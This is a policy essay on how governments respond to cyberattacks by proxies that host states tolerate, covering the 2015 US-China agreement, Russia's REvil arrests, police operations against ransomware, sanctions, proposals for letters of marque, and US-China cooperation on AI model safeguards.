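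The record is also too short to rule out a small risk. Suppose that none of the 429 incidents over 21 years started a war, and that each had the same independent chance of doing so. Statisticians would then put the upper limit on that chance at about 3/429, or 0.7 percent. At that limit, the yearly risk of war would be about 13 percent with 20 incidents a year, roughly the rate in the data, and about 50 percent with 100. The same record is consistent with a chance of 0.01 percent per incident, which would make the yearly risk only 0.2 percent with 20 incidents and 1 percent with 100.

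The severity of attacks probably matters more than their number. Research by Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave, described in Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II*, found that public support for harsh retaliation rises steadily with the damage, without a clear threshold. Nothing in the data scored above 6. The record is therefore a fair guide to how governments will treat more thefts and short outages, even if AI makes them common, but a poor guide to what a government would do if a gang sheltered by its rival killed hundreds of people.

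The best test of the two views is how victim states respond to severe AI-assisted attacks by tolerated groups, especially when relations with the host state are already bad. The old pattern has survived if they keep to arrests, sanctions and limited hacking of the groups' own computers, but not if they start to attack the host state's infrastructure or armed forces. Researchers could look for earlier signs by recording, for each attack, whether AI agents ran it, what the host state knew, how much damage it did and how severe the response was. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, which covers 3,416 incidents from 2000 to 2024, would supply a baseline from before AI agents were in wide use.

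## Whether pressure on host states has worked

Governments have usually responded to attacks tolerated by a host state with negotiations, arrests, sanctions and seizures of servers. Some of these measures are meant to change the host state's behavior, and others to weaken the attackers even if the host state does nothing. Weakening the attackers has worked better so far, though rarely for long. Most of the evidence dates from before attackers had AI agents, which could help them recover faster.

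### The 2015 agreement on commercial spying

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal companies' secrets for commercial advantage. Spying for national security remained acceptable. In *A New Old Threat*, Segal and Laskai recount that the United States seemed ready to impose sanctions that would have overshadowed Xi's first summit there, so China sent a senior party official to negotiate.

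FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 262 successful break-ins by 72 groups that the American security company suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. The number under way dropped from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the US-China agreement of September 2015, so the agreement can't have started it.

Writers disagree about why Chinese cyberespionage declined. The Christian Science Monitor's *Chinese cyberespionage is down. That's a win for Obama's diplomacy* credits American pressure. The decline began soon after US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers in May 2014, and steepened in July 2015, just after the Obama administration finalised its authority to impose sanctions. Goldsmith (2016), in *U.S. Attribution of China’s Cyber-Theft Aids Xi’s Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts*,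 mainly credits Xi's own drive to centralise hacking and stop officials from misusing state resources. On this view, American accusations helped Xi by revealing what subordinates were doing. MIT Technology Review reported another theory, that purely commercial spying may never have been a priority for China's central government, in which case Xi gave up little by renouncing it.

The dates do not settle the matter because the charges and the reforms overlapped. The army's main reorganisation came only at the end of 2015, after most of the fall, but Xi's campaign against corruption had begun by early 2013. The hackers' activity elsewhere is a better clue. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a finding by the security company Kaspersky that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. Segal and Laskai also report more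 attacks in Southeast Asia. A campaign against unauthorised hacking would not obviously have increased attacks on other countries, so American pressure probably had some influence on the choice of targets. However, FireEye's falling total included victims in 25 other countries, and the company could count only the attacks it detected.

The restraint lasted two or three years. *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?* (Segal, 2018) reports an Australian research institute's conclusion in September 2018 that China was clearly or probably breaking its agreements with the United States, Australia and Germany. Two months later Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the 2015 agreement.

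Segal and Laskai give two possible reasons. Beijing may always have meant to continue, and may have used the lull to move the work from conspicuous army hackers to more skilled ones at the Ministry of State Security. Or it may have decided that it had little to gain from keeping its word once the Trump administration imposed tariffs and investment limits. The ministry now relies on a large market of contractors, so pressure on the army may have helped push spying towards proxies. The words "knowingly support" would cover contractors and perhaps some tolerated gangs, but only if the other side could prove what officials knew.

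### Russia's arrest of REvil members

In 2021, the ransomware gang REvil used servers at Kaseya, a Florida software company, to attack the networks of thousands of companies. President Biden then called President Putin and urged him to act against such criminals. Russian authorities detained 14 suspected REvil members in January 2022, which is more than most host states have done at a rival's request.

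However, the arrests came after REvil had already shut down in 2021. Reuters reported that October that American agencies and foreign partners had hacked its servers. Cooperation ended within weeks of the arrests, when Russia invaded Ukraine, and SecurityWeek notes that American and Russian authorities have not worked together on the case since.

The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025) reports that only eight of the 14 suspects reached court, on charges of illegal financial transactions unrelated to the gang's well-known ransomware attacks. Four received prison terms in October 2024, the longest about six years. The other four were sentenced to five years in June 2025 but were released immediately because the judge counted their time in custody.

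More than three years in a Russian jail is a real punishment, but it resulted mostly from the original arrests, and continuing cooperation contributed nothing to it. The case did show that Russian police could find ransomware suspects when the Kremlin wanted them to.

Russia has made other arrests under foreign pressure, including those in the Cryptex money-laundering case. Recorded Future also points to several detentions of Conti and Trickbot members around 2024 that Russian authorities barely publicised, and some of those detained were quickly released. Its analysts think such arrests can satisfy foreign governments while leaving a gang's leadership in place.

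### Police operations against gangs and their suppliers

If the host state will not make arrests, police elsewhere can still seize the computers and services that attackers depend on. During Operation Cronos in February 2024, British, American and European agencies took over the dark-web sites of LockBit, a gang that supplied ransomware to outside hackers, called affiliates. The agencies also arrested affiliates, froze cryptocurrency and exposed the gang's internal data.

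LockBit had a new site within days of losing its servers. But according to Hakmeh and colleagues, affiliates no longer trusted the gang to protect them, its activity dropped sharply, and it had shown little real recovery by early 2026. They consider the damage to its reputation worse than the loss of the servers. However, affiliates who leave LockBit can join other gangs, so its decline does not by itself mean fewer attacks.

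Ransom payments are a better measure of the whole ransomware trade. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, initially estimated that victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023 and $814 million in 2024, a fall of roughly 35 percent. Cronos probably contributed, but another leading gang, BlackCat, closed in March 2024 after apparently cheating an affiliate, and payments also fall when victims keep better backups or refuse to pay.

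Operation Endgame, which began in May 2024, targeted the gangs' suppliers. It began with "loaders", programs that get into a computer and then install other malware, such as ransomware. A second round a year later took down 300 servers and 650 web domains, according to SWP. Uren (2025), in *Law Enforcement Is Finally Making Progress on Ransomware*, welcomed this broader approach but noted that police had to hit two targets, Bumblebee and TrickBot, in both rounds. Recorded Future (2026) found that newer loaders had spread in 2025 and that some hosting companies used by criminals had changed their names and kept operating despite sanctions.

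AI could weaken this strategy. During Endgame, police closed AVCheck, a service that for more than a decade had let criminals test whether security products would detect their malware. The Russian-speaking group GTG-20006 now has AI agents run these tests. If each gang does the work on its own computers, police have no shared service to close. If the agents run on a closed model, its developer can still cut them off.

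In July 2025, police in more than a dozen countries acted against NoName057(16), a group that used volunteers. They disabled over 100 servers, Germany and Spain issued warrants for seven suspected members, and officials warned supporters directly that they were breaking the law. US prosecutors say the group launched more than 1,500 attacks between March 2022 and June 2025, or nearly 40 a month. Hakmeh and colleagues report that the authorities thought some of the less committed volunteers had dropped out, though nobody has verified how many. Pro-Russian groups kept flooding websites in NATO countries with traffic after the operation.

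### The seizure of a Chinese contractor's platforms

The US Justice Department used similar methods against a contractor when it seized three domains used by the Chinese group QTFY in August 2026. According to Lee, the domains supported two platforms: QScan, the group's scanning system, and QTRouter, which relayed the hackers' traffic to hide its origin. Semafor's *China intensifies hacking campaign* lists the Justice Department, NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate among the targets.

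The attorney general said that the government had "disabled" the malicious software, according to MeriTalk, and called this the latest in a series of such operations. It is too soon to know how long the damage will last. The group had been working since May 2018, so even a permanent shutdown would have come after eight years of use. The group scanned an American election system, without success, as late as June 2026.

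Slow detection is common. Lawfare compares two earlier Chinese networks of hijacked devices. The KV botnet ran for at least 22 months before the United States disrupted it in December 2023, and Raptor Train ran for 52 months before its disruption in September 2024. If a network runs for *a* months before a seizure and its owners need *r* months to replace it, the share of time they spend without one is

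f = r / (a + r)

If rebuilding a network took three months (an invented figure), the owners of one like KV would be without it 12 percent of the time, and the owners of one like Raptor Train about 5 percent. If AI cut the rebuilding time to one month, these shares would fall to about 4 and 2 percent. If defenders found each network within six months, the share would rise to 33 percent with a three-month rebuild, or 14 percent with a one-month rebuild. In this example, faster detection would more than offset faster rebuilding, and defenders can use AI for detection too.

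### Sanctions and indictments

Sanctions freeze people's assets and bar them from travel or business. In July 2025 Britain imposed them on 18 officers and three units of Russia's military intelligence service. Hakmeh and colleagues doubt that such measures achieve much in the short term, since the targets often keep little money in the West and Russia has been willing to accept damage to its reputation. They see more value in signalling that attacks have consequences and in getting allies to act together. The European Union has used its own cyber sanctions sparingly, partly because all member states must agree to them.

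Criminal charges mostly restrict travel. German police have caught close to 70 percent of the people they have put on their most-wanted list since 1999, but SWP sees little prospect of arresting the 26 with suspected links to Russia's criminal underground. In 2022 American prosecutors secretly filed charges against 17 people, hoping to catch them abroad, but had made no arrests by the time they published the charges in May 2025.

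Charges sometimes lead to a trial. A third country extradited Victoria Dubranova, a Ukrainian national, to the United States over alleged work for NoName057(16) and another pro-Russian group accused of damaging American water systems. Dubranova pleaded not guilty, and the case was still open in March 2026. South Korea and Italy have also handed over Russians connected with the Phobos ransomware. The risk of arrest is greatest for volunteers and contractors who live outside Russia or want to travel.

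Hakmeh and colleagues conclude that all these measures have brought tactical gains without lasting damage to the businesses that supply proxies. They found no public evidence that Russia has reduced its reliance on proxies. They rank the remedies in three groups and would give the first group priority when resources are limited.

| Priority | What they recommend | Possible use against AI misuse |
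|---|---|---|
| First: weaken proxies directly | Punish hosting companies, cryptocurrency exchanges and toolmakers; prepare joint sanctions in advance; coordinate them with investigations and seizures | Sanction resellers of stolen model access and companies that knowingly run models for attackers |
| Second: add to the pressure | Replace single raids with long campaigns; require technology companies to report proxies | Require developers of closed models to report state-linked attackers they catch |
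| Third: build for the long term | Strengthen police cooperation, help countries that lack investigators, teach the public about influence operations | Train investigators to use developers' logs as evidence |

The ranking is a judgement about what should work, since governments have seldom tried the first group of remedies systematically. Canada, for example, did not sanction suppliers of digital infrastructure for Russia's hybrid operations until November 2025. Sanctions on suppliers also need regular updating, because some hosting companies have survived by changing their names.

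### Hacking back and letters of marque

When arrests are impossible, a government can have its own hackers attack a gang's computers. Since 2018 the US military's Cyber Command has had a strategy of disrupting malicious activity "at its source". The operation against REvil suggests that this can force a gang offline without the host state's help. But the host state may treat the intrusion as an attack on itself, and the gang's members remain free to start again. Hakmeh and colleagues leave open whether their remedies should include such operations, and on what legal terms.

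A more radical proposal would let private companies also act against foreign cybercriminals. In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill that would revive letters of marque for this purpose. These licences once allowed private ships to capture an enemy's vessels. Most European powers gave up the practice in 1856, but the US Constitution still lets Congress grant such letters.

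Supporters can point out that security companies already track many gangs and employ skilled people the government lacks. Privateer captains once had to post a bond, which they could lose if they broke the rules, and Congress could demand the same of hackers. A company paid from recovered ransoms would also cost taxpayers little.

A licensed company attacking foreigners for a government would itself be a proxy. Because a law would have given the company government authority, the United States would probably also bear clearer legal responsibility for it than Russia does for a tolerated gang, even if the company exceeded its licence.

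Paying the company by results would reward it for attacking gangs that have money, which may not be the gangs that endanger hospitals or power stations. The company could also damage innocent people's equipment, since attackers often route traffic through devices they have hijacked in other countries. An AI agent working for the company could damage many such devices before anyone noticed. Russia and China could then issue licences of their own and cite the American example.

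### Cooperation between the United States and China

Two rivals might instead agree to keep dangerous AI away from people neither controls. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare such AI to nuclear material and dangerous pathogens. They want governments to track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and build in safeguards. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons despite the Cold War, and the three authors think Washington and Beijing similarly share an interest in denying terrorists the means to cause mass casualties.

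The argument is strongest for weapons that could harm everyone, such as an engineered virus. It is weaker for ransomware, because a gang that spares its host state's computers may be useful to that state. China would have a stronger reason to cooperate if more attackers chose Chinese targets, as the hacker in Zhuhai did.

Protecting model weights from theft achieves little if the developer intends to publish them. An agreement would also have to cover open release, which the Chinese government has commercial and political reasons to allow and the Trump administration encourages at home.

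US-China relations have given mixed signals in 2026. The dispute over distillation came after Xi called for AI safeguards in July and before his friendly meeting with Trump in Shenzhen. In November 2024, Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that agreement does not restrict anyone outside the two governments.

Another article in Lawfare argues that private companies encouraged both sides to keep the 2015 agreement by publishing evidence that Chinese theft was falling. A promise to test open-weight models and give them safeguards would be easier to check in one respect, because anyone can download a published model and try it. American and British government testers already do this with Chinese models. A promise to stop tolerating hackers is harder to check, because compliance depends on what officials know and whom they decide to arrest.

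### Instruments that could reach a developer's home state

Most of these instruments do not suit a state whose only connection to an attack is that a company there made the model. Police have nobody to arrest if publishing the model was legal. Seizing a download site or hacking the developer would leave every existing copy in circulation, and hacking a lawful company could provoke the escalation the victim wants to avoid.

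Sanctions could put pressure on the developer, which may need foreign chips, investors or customers. The threatened losses would have to exceed the benefits of open release, which they evidently did not when Z.ai was put on the Entity List. Announcing sanctions before a release, and stating clearly which tests would avoid them, would give a developer more reason to change course than punishing it afterwards.

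Investigators can get more from a home state willing to cooperate. European rules that began to apply in August 2026 let investigators in one EU country request certain data directly from service providers in another. If the rules cover a closed model's developer, police could obtain an attacker's account records without going through slower requests between governments.

A bargain between governments suits open-weight models best, because it can set conditions before publication. The two sides could promise to test each model for hacking and biological dangers, give trusted defenders early access, and delay publishing any model that crosses an agreed threshold. Either side could still abandon the bargain when relations worsened, as China may have done with the 2015 agreement.
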